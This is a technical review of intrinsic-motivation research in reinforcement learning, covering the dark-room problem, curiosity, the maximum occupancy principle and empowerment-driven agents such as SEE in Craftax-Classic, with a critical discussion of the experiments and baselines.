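An agent that only wants to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay there. This objection arose in neuroscience, where Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things act to minimise surprise, or more exactly free energy, which is never smaller than surprise. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents a debate about the objection between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

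Friston replies that surprise depends on a model. The principle concerns H(s|m), the average surprise given the agent's model m, rather than H(s), the entropy of what the agent senses, which is zero in a room that is always dark. The model includes expectations from evolution as well as from learning. If an agent expects light 99% of the time, each dark moment carries 6.6 bits of surprise and each lit moment only 0.01, so the agent leaves the dark room. Some animals do live in caves, and Friston says their models expect darkness.

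Friston's reply works only if the agent's expectations stay fixed. An agent that re-estimates its probabilities from recent experience would get used to the dark at about the rate in the door column above. Berseth and colleagues' agent does this, starting afresh in every run, so the reply doesn't apply to it. Ending a game to return to a familiar opening looks very much like sitting in the dark room. An unstable world and a rule that blocked that way out kept the agent from settling there.

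Thornton objected that the reply makes the principle nearly empty. He imagined four robots filming a football match, all minimising surprise but each calculating probabilities in its own way. When a pink blob appears, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to see it more clearly. Another does nothing, a third wanders off and ends up looking at a tartan flag, and the last identifies an elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answered that evolution, or a robot's designer, would select the model with the lowest average surprise. Clark accepted that creatures like us would not stay in a dark room, but doubted that the principle alone could explain how we acquired our particular expectations.

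Thornton's objection seems right for artificial agents, because a designer can put a task into the model. Berseth and colleagues, for example, filled a Tetris agent's record in advance with a picture of a board they wanted, such as a checkerboard, and the agent arranged its pieces to resemble it. Expectations set in this way act much like a task-specific reward.

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* dismisses the dark-room problem as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise", but treats what motivates an agent to explore new states as a separate question. Under this account, an agent could leave the dark room for a well-lit one and stay there. An agent that maximizes predictive information avoids both this trap and the noisy screen.

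### The alarm that agents do not check

A newer objection applies even to agents that maximise their reward perfectly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent first makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the machine's display goes blank. If it plays, the display stays on, and each button press produces a digit that depends on the button and a colour that depends on a fair coin. The agent knows this rule in advance, so it has nothing to learn from the display. It can observe the alarm whichever option it chooses.

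Inspecting is better in the sense that an inspecting agent can perfectly imitate what a playing agent would have seen, by flipping its own coin for the colours and copying the record of the alarm. A playing agent can't imitate the result of an inspection, because silence, however long it lasts, fits both an alarm that will never ring and one that will ring later.

All the same, agents that maximise any of three common rewards skip the inspection:

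- **Prediction error.** Both choices earn an average of 2 bits at the start. After that, the coloured display earns 1 bit each time it responds, and a blank display earns nothing. This is the fair coin again.
- **Empowerment.** The agent controls the digit, which is worth 1 bit whenever the display is about to respond. A blank display is worth nothing.
- **Count-based novelty.** The bonus for an observation is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has seen it before. After an inspection, nearly every observation is the same, so the bonus shrinks quickly. Playing spreads the counts over more observations and earns roughly 70% more over a long run, even if the agent keeps pressing one button. Every best policy skips the inspection in runs of 64 steps or more.

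The display combines the noisy screen with the controllable toy that can trap an empowered agent. Filtering out noise would not be enough, because the digit isn't noise.

Rewards based on changes in belief do better. The agent assigns a probability to each possible world and updates these probabilities as it observes. Information gain favours inspecting the machine in runs of any fixed length, and also in endless runs if later rewards count for less. But if an endless run counts all rewards equally, every policy collects the same 2 bits in total, whether or not it inspects the machine. Without inspecting, the agent either eventually hears the alarm or becomes ever more confident that it will not ring.

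Rewarding large changes in belief can also lead an agent to learn less. Suppose one option reveals four hidden bits at once, and another reveals only three of them, one at a time. There are 16 equally likely worlds. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in their probabilities, the full answer gives a reward of 1.875. Each of the three partial answers gives 1, for a total of 3, so the agent chooses the partial answers. Rewarding information gain would favor the full answer, which provides 4 bits, over the partial ones, which provide 3 in total.

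Viteri and colleagues prove that a belief-based reward leads to full exploration under these conditions:

- The numbers of possible worlds, actions and observations are all finite.
- The agent initially gives every possible world a probability above zero.
- The undiscounted rewards add up to the expected change in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs. Roughly, this is a function that rises on average whenever evidence changes those beliefs. Information gain meets this condition.
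- Some available policy can explore fully. A machine that lets the agent read only one of two hidden bits rules this out, whatever the reward.

If the first three conditions hold, any strict improvement in exploration raises the score. The proof needs further restrictions when there are infinitely many possible worlds, as with the alarm's unlimited delays. The researchers also construct a score that works for any set of worlds, but they prove that no general algorithm can calculate such a score.

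The alarm is a constructed counterexample, so it is weak evidence of how often real environments contain such a choice. It also assumes a perfect maximiser, whereas an agent that learns by trial and error would probably inspect the machine a few times during training and could remember what it found. A more serious problem is that the conditions for success require a complete list of possible worlds with a probability for each, which nobody can write for Super Mario Bros. Practical agents have to use stand-ins such as disagreement between models or learning progress, which the proof doesn't cover.

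### Curiosity without reward in 2025 and 2026

In 2017 and 2018, researchers let a curiosity-driven agent play a game and measured how far it got. By 2026, researchers mostly used curiosity to collect experience for training something else. Keller and colleagues compared 24 drives, using one policy to explore under each drive and a separate policy to learn the task from the resulting world model. To test how quickly agents adapted to a new task, they discarded the earlier task policy and kept only the world model and the recorded experience.

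On this measure, curiosity was the strongest of the three families of drives overall. Plain prediction error did especially well in Craftax, and simple versions of curiosity often matched or beat more elaborate ones. Keller and colleagues suggest that a good world model already supplies much of the structure that exploration needs. This is evidence that curiosity helps with later tasks, but the agents still need a task reward at the end.

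*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) similarly uses curiosity to gather material for world models and for written advice about Game Boy games. The agents receive no game reward, but earn points for screens unlike those already seen in the current run and for new lines of dialogue. A new line changes only a small part of the screen, so the designers had to specify where each game displays its text. They also cleared the agent's memory of past screens at the start of every run to keep the reward stable. As a result, each agent settled on a single high-scoring route and repeated it.

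A lifelong memory would make such a route less rewarding each time the agent took it. This may help explain why Never Give Up, which uses both kinds of memory, transferred and adapted best when Keller and colleagues tested agents on image-based tasks that build on simpler skills.

Belikov argues that more capable agents may need several complementary drives, along with limits such as scarce energy. He proposes an experiment in which the agent must keep finding resources, so it can't stay in one rewarding spot indefinitely. This limit would make a quiet world unstable, as the falling pieces do in Tetris, but it would also be another rule added by the designer.

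## Maximising the variety of future actions and states

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had already run experiments with scarce energy, the limit Belikov proposes. Several of their simulated agents burn energy at every step and die when it runs out. The agents follow the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards them for keeping their actions and the states they reach varied, now and in the future. The formula has no term for food, enemies or survival, yet the agents find food, lure a cat away from it and keep a pole from falling. Whether this counts as behaviour without task-specific reward depends a good deal on how the simulation treats death.

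### Rewarding unlikely steps

Suppose an agent in state s chooses action a with probability π(a|s), and the world then moves to state s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). The reward for that step is

r = −α ln π(a|s) − β ln p(s′|s,a)

The reward is higher when the action and its outcome were less likely. The weights α and β set how much each counts. An agent can't increase its reward by always choosing a rare action, because the action would no longer be rare. It gets the most reward on average by spreading its choices.

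A reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ as much as an immediate one, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the average total:

V(s) = average of Σₜ γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ,aₜ)]

H(A|s) is the entropy of the agent's action in state s, and H(S′|s,a) is the entropy of the next state given s and the chosen action a. The discount replaces a fixed horizon.

Kappen's objection to path entropy doesn't apply to this sum because the available actions, and so the amount added at each step, depend on the state. An agent beside a wall can't choose to walk into it, and a dead agent has only one action, staying dead. In open space where the available actions are the same in every state, the drive produces a plain random walk.

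### Where the entropy comes from

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues wanted to measure how much of the space of possible paths an agent occupies. They placed four conditions on the gain C from a step with probability p:

1. The gain depends only on p.
2. Less likely steps bring a larger gain.
3. The gain changes smoothly with p.
4. The average gain from a two-step path equals the average gain from its first step plus the average gain from its second.

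They prove that only C(p) = −k ln p, where k is any positive constant, satisfies all four conditions. Two coin flips illustrate the last condition. If the gain were 1 − p, each flip would bring 0.5, for a total of 1, but the two-flip path, with probability ¼, would bring only 0.75. With −ln p, each flip brings 0.693 and the path brings 1.386, which is the sum of the two.

The proof is limited because its first condition doesn't depend on what an action does. With Jung and colleagues' 100 actions, 99 of them identical, an agent rewarded for varied actions can collect ln 100 = 4.61 nats per step. The derivation also gives actions and outcomes equal weight, but the researchers then allow any weights, and in most experiments they set α to 1 and β to 0, so that only the variety of actions counts. This makes no difference in a deterministic world, where the response to an action has no entropy,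 but it does when other creatures move at random.

### How avoiding death follows

With α = 1 and β = 0, the best achievable value and the best policy are

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp[γ V̄(s,a)]

π(a|s) = exp[γ V̄(s,a)] / Σ_b exp[γ V̄(s,b)]

where V̄(s,a) is the average value of the states that action a can lead to, and the sum over b runs over all available actions. The agent favours actions that lead to valuable states but never quite rules out the others. To find V, a program starts from any guess, puts it into the right-hand side of the first equation, and repeats. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this always converges to the same answer.

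Suppose an agent has four actions at every step. Three are safe and change nothing, while the fourth kills it. A dead agent has only one action, so its entropy and its value are zero. With a discount of 0.9, the value of being alive satisfies

V = ln(3e^(0.9V) + 1)

where the 1 comes from the fatal action, since e⁰ = 1. The solution is about 10.99. Each safe action then has a weight of about 19,700 against 1 for the fatal one, so the agent chooses the fatal action about once in 59,000 steps.

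The agent avoids the fatal action because death ends all later variety, even though the formula has no explicit penalty for dying. Using all four actions evenly would raise the entropy of a single choice from 1.10 to 1.39 nats, but the agent would then survive for only four steps on average, and its value would be 4.27.

How strongly it does so depends on the discount:

| Discount | Value of being alive | Frequency of the fatal action |
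|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.39 nats | Once in 11 steps |
| 0.9 | 10.99 | Once in 59,000 steps |
| 0.99 | 109.86 | Once in about 5 × 10⁴⁷ steps |

### Four rooms and a cat

The first experiment used four connected rooms, each five cells by five, with food in one corner. The agent could move to any neighbouring cell or stay put. Each step used one unit of energy, each step on food added 10, and the agent could store up to 100. Over runs of 50,000 steps, it visited every cell in all four rooms, except when the food provided much less energy. When its own energy was low, it headed for food with little or no randomness.

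An agent that chose each move with equal probability starved early. The researchers also built a survival agent, which earned one point for each step it was alive and a tiny bonus for food. They made it act at random 45% of the time to add variety, because at that rate it lived about as long as the occupancy agent. The survival agent still spent most of its time near one food source.

In one variation, any action taken in one of the rooms moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell. When β was above zero, this room attracted the agent, much as television static attracts agents driven by curiosity. Agents with a larger β spent more time there, but agents that gave more weight to the future spent less, because they couldn't reliably reach food from inside the room.

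In the second world, a mouse has a small home that a cat can't enter. The field outside has one food source and an obstacle in the middle. The mouse dies if it starves or the cat catches it. The occupancy mouse often approached the cat and then ran around the obstacle, so that the cat followed and left the food unguarded. The mouse ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy but risked capture when it was close to starving.

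The mouse driven to maximise the variety of its future actions and states circled clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse whose goal was survival had a similar lifespan and also circled, but up to 90% of its circuits were clockwise. The drive to maximise variety therefore explains the mouse's varied routes better than it explains the circling. Neither mouse had to discover circling from experience, because both planned with exact knowledge of the cat's position and the probability of each move the cat could make.

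### A pole that keeps swinging

In the cart and pole experiment, the agent could push the cart hard or gently in either direction, or do nothing. It used most of the track and swung the pole from side to side, a behaviour the researchers call dancing. The survival agent kept the pole nearly vertical, and it showed little more variety when the researchers added random actions.

The agent keeps the pole up here because a fall counts as death, which leaves it no choice of actions. If a fallen pole could go on swinging and the track had no ends, all five actions would be available in every state. Every state would then have the same value, and the agent would push at random. An agent that maximises empowerment, by contrast, raises a hanging pole without any rule about falling.

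Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also made pushes on the right half of the track fail some of the time. Agents with β = 0 avoided that side more as failures became more common. Agents with β = 1 spent the most time there at an intermediate failure rate, which makes sense because a push that always fails is as predictable as one that never fails.

### Freeing a pet

The researchers describe the next experiment as a basic form of altruism. An agent and its pet share an arena of five by five cells, which a fence can divide down the middle. The fence stops only the pet, which moves at random. The agent can open or close the fence with a lever in one corner. Neither animal nor agent needs food or can die.

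With β = 0, the fence was open about half the time. The lever gives the agent one more action in that corner, so it flips the lever back and forth for variety. As β increased to 1, the fence stayed open nearly all the time and the pet roamed the whole arena. The agent gave up some variety in its own actions for more variety in the pet's position.

The layout determines the size of the incentive. A pet confined to two columns has four or six possible next cells, including its current one, and its next position has an average entropy of about 1.67 nats. Opening the fence raises the maximum to nine cells and the average entropy to about 1.95 nats. The agent gains the difference of 0.28 nats at every step.

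"Altruism" seems too generous a word for this behaviour. The agent would also free a randomly rolling ball, and it would open the fence even if the pet were safer inside. If the agent could predict the pet's route to a place it liked, the pet's movement would have no entropy and the agent would gain nothing by freeing it.

### A body with four legs

To test whether the drive scales up, the researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot. A run ended if the robot's torso dropped too low or rose too high. The robot learned to steady itself and walk around, and it sometimes jumped or spun. Survival agents with similar lifespans stayed closer to where they started and spent long periods hardly moving.

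In another version, the robot also had an energy store and could sense the position of a food source. It walked straight to the food, then wandered around at varying speeds. According to the preprint's supplement, the occupancy agents reached the food much sooner than the survival agents. The researchers left out one of the five survival agents because it often failed to reach the food, which if anything made the survival agents' results look better.

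This is the best evidence that an agent can learn under the drive without knowing the physics in advance. It also goes beyond the derivation, which covers only finite sets of actions and states. For continuous actions, entropy depends on the units. A force spread evenly over a range of 2 units has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but in units four times larger the same range is 0.5 and the entropy is −0.69. Because death is fixed at zero, an agent using the larger units would do best to die immediately.

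### Comparison with empowerment and free energy

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested two other kinds of agent in the four rooms and on the cart. In the rooms, the empowered agent looked five steps ahead and went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. On the cart, it kept the pole close to vertical, making constant small corrections. The only randomness in its behaviour came from errors in estimating empowerment.

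The other agent used active inference, the part of Friston's free-energy theory that deals with choosing actions. The designer specifies which states the agent prefers, and the agent acts to make its future states match those preferences. The researchers prove that the best policy in their version is deterministic except when actions tie. The agent behaves exactly like the survival agent if it prefers all living states equally, the world is deterministic, and it plans over an infinite, discounted future.

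Kiefer disputes how far this result extends. He argues that a fuller version of active inference also maximises the entropy of the agent's policies, so the agent need not settle on a single policy. He adds that these agents could see everything, so the part of the theory that deals with reducing uncertainty had no effect. Both points seem fair. The empowered agent's lack of variety also comes partly from its rule of always taking the step with the highest score, and a comparison based on variety favours the drive that maximises variety.

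Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' better argument for valuing variety is that animals' behaviour stays variable after they have learned a task. Mice occasionally make random choices in simple two-option tasks even after long training. Adult male songbirds vary their songs more when alone than when courting. An agent that only maximises reward doesn't need this variability, because there is always a deterministic policy at least as good as any other. But an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for varied actions would also stay variable, so these observations don't favour the occupancy principle over that alternative.

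### Is there really no reward?

The designers wrote energy, food and death into these worlds and decided which actions are available in each state, which determines what counts as variety. In the example with three safe actions and one fatal one, suppose the dead agent still had four actions, none of which did anything. Being dead and being alive would both be worth 13.86 nats, and the agent would choose the fatal action one time in four.

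Kiefer makes a related objection from physics. When a real organism dies, its boundary with the environment breaks down and disorder increases, so death "ought to be attractive" to an agent that seeks entropy. In his view, the agents avoid death only because the model divides the world into actions and states beforehand and gives a dead agent no actions to vary.

An identity in Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' supplement makes the problem more precise. If n(s) is the number of actions available in state s, the entropy of the agent's choice is

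H(A|s) = ln n(s) − D(s)

where D(s) measures how far the policy departs from choosing evenly. The first term is a fixed function of the state. In the four-action example it pays 1.39 for every step alive and nothing for being dead. By the researchers' own definition, a fixed payment of this kind is an extrinsic reward. They also tested an agent that minimised D alone. It had no preference between life and death, and it died very quickly.

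So the drive in effect rewards the agent for staying alive with many actions available and penalises it for acting predictably. Nobody chose the number 1.39 directly. It came from counting what the agent could do, which makes the drive different from a score for keeping a pole upright. But someone still chose the list of actions and decided that a dead agent's list has only one entry.

The researchers acknowledge that energy and absorbing states are "critical" for interesting behaviour, and that with β = 0 their objective is the same as a standard reinforcement learning objective (reward plus action entropy) with the reward set to zero. They respond that a reward function specifies what an agent should accomplish, whereas an absorbing state specifies only what it should avoid. The agent has to work out for itself subgoals such as eating.

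Another experiment in the four rooms supports this. Agents with a small energy store ate often, and agents with a large one mostly ignored food. The researchers saw a very similar pattern in agents rewarded for eating when they varied the weight of that reward relative to entropy, so an energy limit can take the place of a food reward.

This is a good answer to the charge that the designers rewarded eating or circling the obstacle. It is weaker as evidence for the drive, because the survival agents got much the same information about death from their one point per step, and they also found food, evaded the cat and kept the pole up. The occupancy principle adds varied behaviour where variety is safe.

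### Food that the agent cannot see

In the original experiments, the agents always knew the full state of the world. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) removes that assumption. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Either source may be empty, and the agent can tell only by standing on it.

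The agent therefore tracks the probability that each source is full, and the value of its situation depends on these probabilities, its position and its energy. In the main version, a full source has a 20% chance of emptying at each step, and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling. After seeing a full source, the agent estimates an 80% chance that it is still full one step later, 68% after two steps and 54% after five. The other corner is eight steps away, so by the time the agent gets there, its last observation of the first source is almost useless.

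The occupancy agent wandered and switched between food sources when it had more than about 15 of a possible 30 units of energy. Below that, it headed for food. An empowered agent stayed around one source, but it could look only five steps ahead, too few to take the other source into account.

This time the researchers let the active inference agent act with some randomness. With very little, it survived for an average of 4,883 steps but spent 99.8% of its time on one food source. With a lot, it explored widely and survived for 539 steps. At the setting where it lived about as long as the occupancy agent, the two still behaved differently:

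| | Occupancy | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time standing on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that the occupancy agent combines survival and exploration, while active inference has to trade one for the other. The discount affects how carefully an occupancy agent behaves, so their claim that it has no parameter to tune is a little too strong. Both agents used the same discount of 0.99, however.

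The comparison also depends on the penalty for dying. The researchers set it at 100 for the active inference agent, though they calculate that its stated preferences imply about 1,382. At the higher figure, the agent lived much longer and explored much less. At zero, the more random versions of the agent scored better by starving, because each step alive adds to the total they are trying to minimise. The occupancy agent can value death at zero and still avoid it, because each step alive with a choice of actions adds to its score.

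## Tool use and building in a Minecraft-like game

The occupancy agents could alter their surroundings only by using a lever that moved a fence. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) had already given an empowerment-driven agent earth blocks to dig up and put down, and it built stairs, bridges and dams. In October 2026, Ji and colleagues reported in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that an empowerment-driven agent in a much larger game had learned to gather wood, make tools and wall itself in. How much of this behavior the drive explains depends a good deal on which parts of the game it covered.

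### Stairs, bridges and dams

The block-world agent has 12 actions. It can step in four directions, climbing one block if necessary, and it can pick up or put down a block on any of its six sides. It can also destroy the block it is carrying or do nothing. Before each turn, a program simulates all 12 actions and estimates the empowerment the agent would have over the next 15 steps after each one. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

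This world is deterministic, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes, as in the empty room. Salge and colleagues counted two outcomes as different only if the agent ended up in different places.

The first experiment used the same program with three different bodies, in a world three blocks wide, three long and eight high, with earth in the lower five levels. The standard body dug down and piled the blocks into staircases. A body that couldn't climb usually stayed where it was, because it could not have got out of a hole. A flying body cleared the earth from the middle, because blocks only obstruct a body that can fly. The arrangement of blocks after 1,000 turns was enough to tell how the agent moved.

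In another world, a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of the ground, and touching lava was fatal. The agent picked up a block, set it down over the stream and crossed. The program had no goal of building a bridge, but holding a block already let the agent reach more places within 15 steps, and setting it down added more. In a third world, where lava spread across the ground, the agent ended up on a small island, in a sealed cave or behind a dam, depending on chance. It survived in all of the roughly 50 runs.

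The results show that a single drive can produce quite different structures depending on the agent's body and the dangers it faces. But the agent had an exact model of its world, and because it counted the places it could reach, it was almost certain to value stairs and bridges. Salge and colleagues expected that an agent might build other things if it also sensed the blocks around it.

### Why exact calculation stops at small worlds

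Twelve actions give 12¹⁵, or about 15 quadrillion, sequences of 15 steps. Salge and colleagues therefore sampled 1,000 sequences at random for each state and counted the places they reached. If a random sequence leads to place s with probability p(s), then m samples find on average

Σ [1 − (1 − p(s))ᵐ]

places. When ten places are equally likely, 50 samples find 9.95 of them. When one place takes 91% of the sequences and nine others take 1% each, 50 samples find only 4.6. The estimate therefore favours places that many sequences reach. The researchers see this as an advantage, because a single blocked path is less likely to cut the agent off from such places.

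This shortcut works only in a world without chance, where reaching a place once proves that the agent can reach it again by repeating the same actions. If animals wander at random, one visit proves very little, and the agent needs to know the probability of each outcome of each action sequence. A longer horizon also makes the sampling less accurate, because there are more outcomes to find.

Ji and colleagues add that empowerment is hard to maximise because an agent needs to know the empowerment of every state it might reach, and calculating it for even one state requires searching for the best way to behave there.

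### Having options and using them

Skill discovery offers a way round the counting. The agent learns a set of policies, called skills, each with its own label z. At the start of a run, the program draws a label at random and the agent follows the matching policy. A second network, the classifier, then tries to infer the label from where the agent went. The agent's reward is

r = log q(z|s₀,s₊) − log p(z)

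where s₀ is the starting state, s₊ is a later state, p(z) is the chance of drawing that label, and q is the probability the classifier gives it.

Suppose four skills each lead to a different cell, and the classifier identifies each skill with certainty. Every skill then earns log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits. If two of the skills lead to the same cell, the classifier can give each only a probability of ½, so they earn 1 bit each and the average falls to 1.5. The average reward equals the mutual information between label and outcome when the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, and is lower otherwise.

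Variational Intrinsic Control (2016) applied this idea to the state in which each skill ended. DIAYN (2019), the drive that best matched the walking flies, trained skills to be recognisable from the states along the way. Neither method rewards the agent for finding a good state to start from.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the gap in *The Geometry of Empowerment* with a hiker on a mountain. The hiker can stay on the summit, where every trail is open, or set off down one of them. Potential empowerment measures the options available at a state, and effective empowerment measures how far a particular set of skills makes use of them. Philippe Capdepuy drew this distinction in 2011. In symbols, for a set of skills π,

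E_eff(π, s₀) = I(Z; S₊ | s₀)

E_pot(s₀) = max over π of E_eff(π, s₀)

In a corner of the empty five-by-five room, an agent can reach six cells in two steps, so its potential empowerment is 2.58 bits. If it has learned only two skills, one for walking along each wall, its effective empowerment is 1 bit. Better skills can raise that to at most 2.58 bits. The agent has to walk to the centre to get the 3.70 bits available there, and ordinary skill discovery gives it no reason to.

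### Two policies that take turns

Ji and colleagues call their algorithm SEE, for "Skills Estimate Empowerment". It trains one policy to carry out skills and another, the potential policy, to go where the skills work best. In their version of the game, each training episode goes like this:

1. The potential policy controls the agent for 100 steps.
2. The program records the state s₀, draws a random label, and hands control to the skill policy for up to 900 steps.
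3. The classifier practises picking the true label out of thousands, given s₀ and a later state.
4. The skill policy learns to act so that the classifier recognises its label.
5. For each state, the program averages the total score that eight random skills can expect from there. This average is the state's estimated empowerment, and the potential policy receives it as a reward.

The mid-episode handover lets the agent practise skills in the places the potential policy takes it. When Ji and colleagues trained both policies from the usual starting state instead, the potential policy unlocked few of the game's achievements.

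Each label is a direction, given by 16 numbers in the game. A network φ places every state on a learned map, and the classifier's raw score is high if the agent has moved across the map in the label's direction:

f = z · (φ(s₊) − φ(s₀)) / 0.1

The raw score doesn't measure information, because many other labels may fit the same movement equally well. The program corrects for this by subtracting the logarithm of the average of eᶠ over 1,024 labels. The estimate is a lower bound on potential empowerment only with the full correction, and even then the proof assumes a perfect classifier. The correction also discourages exploration, so Ji and colleagues leave it out for the first 30% of training, phase it in, and apply it fully for the last 20%.

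The later state given to the classifier comes 20 steps after s₀ on average. The drive's horizon is therefore close to the block-world agent's 15 steps, although each skill runs for much longer.

### Crafter and its scores

The game is a version of Crafter, which Hafner modelled on Minecraft (*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, 2021). The player sees a small part of a 64-by-64 grid of grassland, forest, lakes and caves, and the map changes every episode. The player has to eat, drink, sleep, and avoid zombies and skeletons. Hafner made survival difficult partly because players in earlier games could often survive by doing nothing, which let agents satisfy some intrinsic drives trivially.

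The game has 22 achievements, some of which require others first. The player can make a table from wood, then use it to turn more wood into a pickaxe. With the pickaxe, the player can collect stone to make a furnace. With a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron, the player can make the iron pickaxe needed to collect a diamond. Each achievement earns one point the first time it happens in an episode. The player also loses 0.1 points for each unit of health lost and gains 0.1 for each unit regained.

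Ji and colleagues tested SEE in Craftax-Classic, a close copy of Crafter that runs up to 250 times faster (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024, *Craftax*). After a billion steps, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode without receiving any points. This is an average over five training runs, with 128 new worlds for each.

The best earlier intrinsic method, C-TeC, reached about 5.5. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method, which rewards agents for reaching states with unpredictable futures. In that paper, the C-TeC agent unlocked more achievements than three established exploration methods.

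Agents trained on the game's own points do far better. Matthews and colleagues trained an agent for a billion steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and it scored about 90% of the maximum. It reliably unlocked all but two achievements. It collected a diamond fairly often, but rarely ate a plant it had grown. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent that reached 72.5% in only a million steps, using a learned model that predicts the next image partly by copying pieces of the last one.

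| Player | What it was trained on | Training steps | Points or achievements per episode, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Nothing | None | 2.1 |
| Plan2Explore | Curiosity | 1 million | 2.1 |
| C-TeC | Unpredictable futures | 1 billion | About 5.5 |
| SEE | Empowerment over the inventory | 1 billion | 7 to 8 |
| Human experts | Instructions and several hours of practice | – | 14.3 |
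| Model that copies image pieces | The game's points | 1 million | 15.9 |
| PPO with memory | The game's points | 1 billion | About 20 |

The rows for random actions, Plan2Explore and human experts come from Hafner. Plan2Explore got no more points than random actions, although it made a wooden pickaxe about ten times as often.

Kim's agent got more points than the human experts but did worse on Hafner's official score (35.6% against 50.5%). That score is a kind of geometric mean of the success rates, so it gives more weight to rare achievements. It also includes every episode of an agent's training, even the weak early ones, while the people had practised beforehand. The gap between the agent's final ability and theirs is therefore probably smaller than the gap between the two percentages.

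SEE can't fairly be expected to match agents that train on the points, so the comparison with C-TeC is a better test of the drive. But the conditions of that comparison were less equal than they appear. To train its classifier, SEE copies the game in the middle of an episode and plays on from the copy with new skills. This adds 0.9 simulated steps for every step that Ji and colleagues count, so the billion steps were actually about 1.9 billion. A robot couldn't copy its surroundings like this. Ji and colleagues also took the figure of 5.5 from earlier work and didn't test C-TeC on the same limited set of variables as SEE.

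### An ant, a ball and three cubes

The same algorithm controlled two simulated bodies with continuous movements. The four-legged ant from the empowerment experiments walked to the centre of its arena or to the ball, depending on which variables the drive covered. The other body was a gripper, with three cubes in the corner of a play area. The drive covered only the cubes' positions. The potential policy moved the gripper behind the cubes and held it there, and the skills then knocked the cubes in different directions.

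Ji and colleagues compared SEE with VIM (2015) and LatentGCE (2021), which also estimate empowerment with neural networks but measure it using action sequences fixed in advance. The ant barely moved under either method when empowerment was measured over its whole state. When empowerment was measured over the ball alone, the ant trained with LatentGCE sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where the ant should have little influence over it. Under both methods, the gripper disturbed the cubes but didn't stay near them.

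These comparisons are useful, but the baselines were fragile. Neither method had complete public code, so Ji and colleagues had to write parts of LatentGCE and all of VIM. They tested both on two easy problems, a pendulum and a ball in a box. Their LatentGCE correctly assigned the highest empowerment to the pendulum's upright position and the centre of the box. VIM failed on both problems, as it had in earlier work, so its failure with the ant is not very surprising.

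### Higher estimates and better behaviour

If empowerment produces the useful behaviour, better estimates of empowerment should go with better behaviour. In several of the experiments they didn't.

The classifier's score estimates empowerment only after a correction that converts it into a measure of information. Agents trained in Craftax-Classic without this correction unlocked more than 9 achievements, the most of any version, while agents trained with the full correction from the start unlocked far fewer. The agent that unlocked 7 to 8 achievements was following a mixture of the corrected and uncorrected scores, because under the published schedule the correction had a weight of only 0.4 after a billion steps.

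Another version trained the classifier on pairs of states from anywhere in a skill's run, instead of only pairs that start at the handover. In Craftax-Classic, it scored well on achievements while its empowerment estimate collapsed. With the ant, it worked better than the version closer to the definition, whose classifier learned to recognise skills from tiny movements.

A more flexible classifier caused a similar problem. When the drive covered the ant's whole state, this classifier gave higher empowerment estimates than the standard one, but the ant ended up far from the centre. In the ball experiment, the ball reached only 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training with the flexible classifier, compared with 539 with the standard one. To keep tiny movements from counting as distinct skills, Ji and colleagues also had to add noise to the states the classifier saw in the ant and gripper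 experiments, as Jung and colleagues had with the pendulum.

So the achievements are good evidence that rewarding recognisable skills makes an agent do more in this game, but weaker evidence for empowerment itself. The achievement count also covers the whole episode, most of which the skill policy controls. In one episode shown by Ji and colleagues, the agent obtained wood, a table and a wooden sword during the potential policy's 100 steps. It obtained the pickaxe, stone and furnace only after the skill policy took over, when it was using its options rather than gathering them.

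### The choice of variables

In Craftax-Classic, the agent's policies received 1,345 numbers describing its surroundings and condition. The classifier received only 12, which described the inventory. The agent can carry six kinds of material and six kinds of tool.

Ji and colleagues restricted the drive so the agent wouldn't seek precise control over its health, hunger and thirst, for instance by learning a skill for losing health. The concern is reasonable, and the block-world agent's drive was similarly limited to its location. But in both cases, as with the ant's ball, a person decided which variables mattered.

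The restriction also overlaps heavily with the measure of success. Twelve of the 22 achievements are for obtaining one of the 12 things, and four more are for placing something made from them, such as a table or a furnace. Only drinking, eating a cow, eating a plant, waking up and defeating the two kinds of enemy fall outside the inventory. An agent that learned to vary what it carried would therefore collect achievements under almost any drive.

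Two further experiments could separate the effect of the drive from that of the choice of variables. One would give C-TeC or a curiosity method only the inventory, and the other would give SEE's classifier all the variables. Ji and colleagues report neither experiment for Craftax-Classic.

### The tools and the house

The agent's tool use goes well beyond the discs in a tube. It learned from experience, without a model of the game, and had many other things it could do. But six of the game's 17 actions each make a particular tool, so the agent only had to discover when those actions work, not invent the tools. Making a pickaxe also raises the agent's score even if it never uses the pickaxe, because having one is among the 12 variables. The pickaxe can then raise the score again by giving access to stone.

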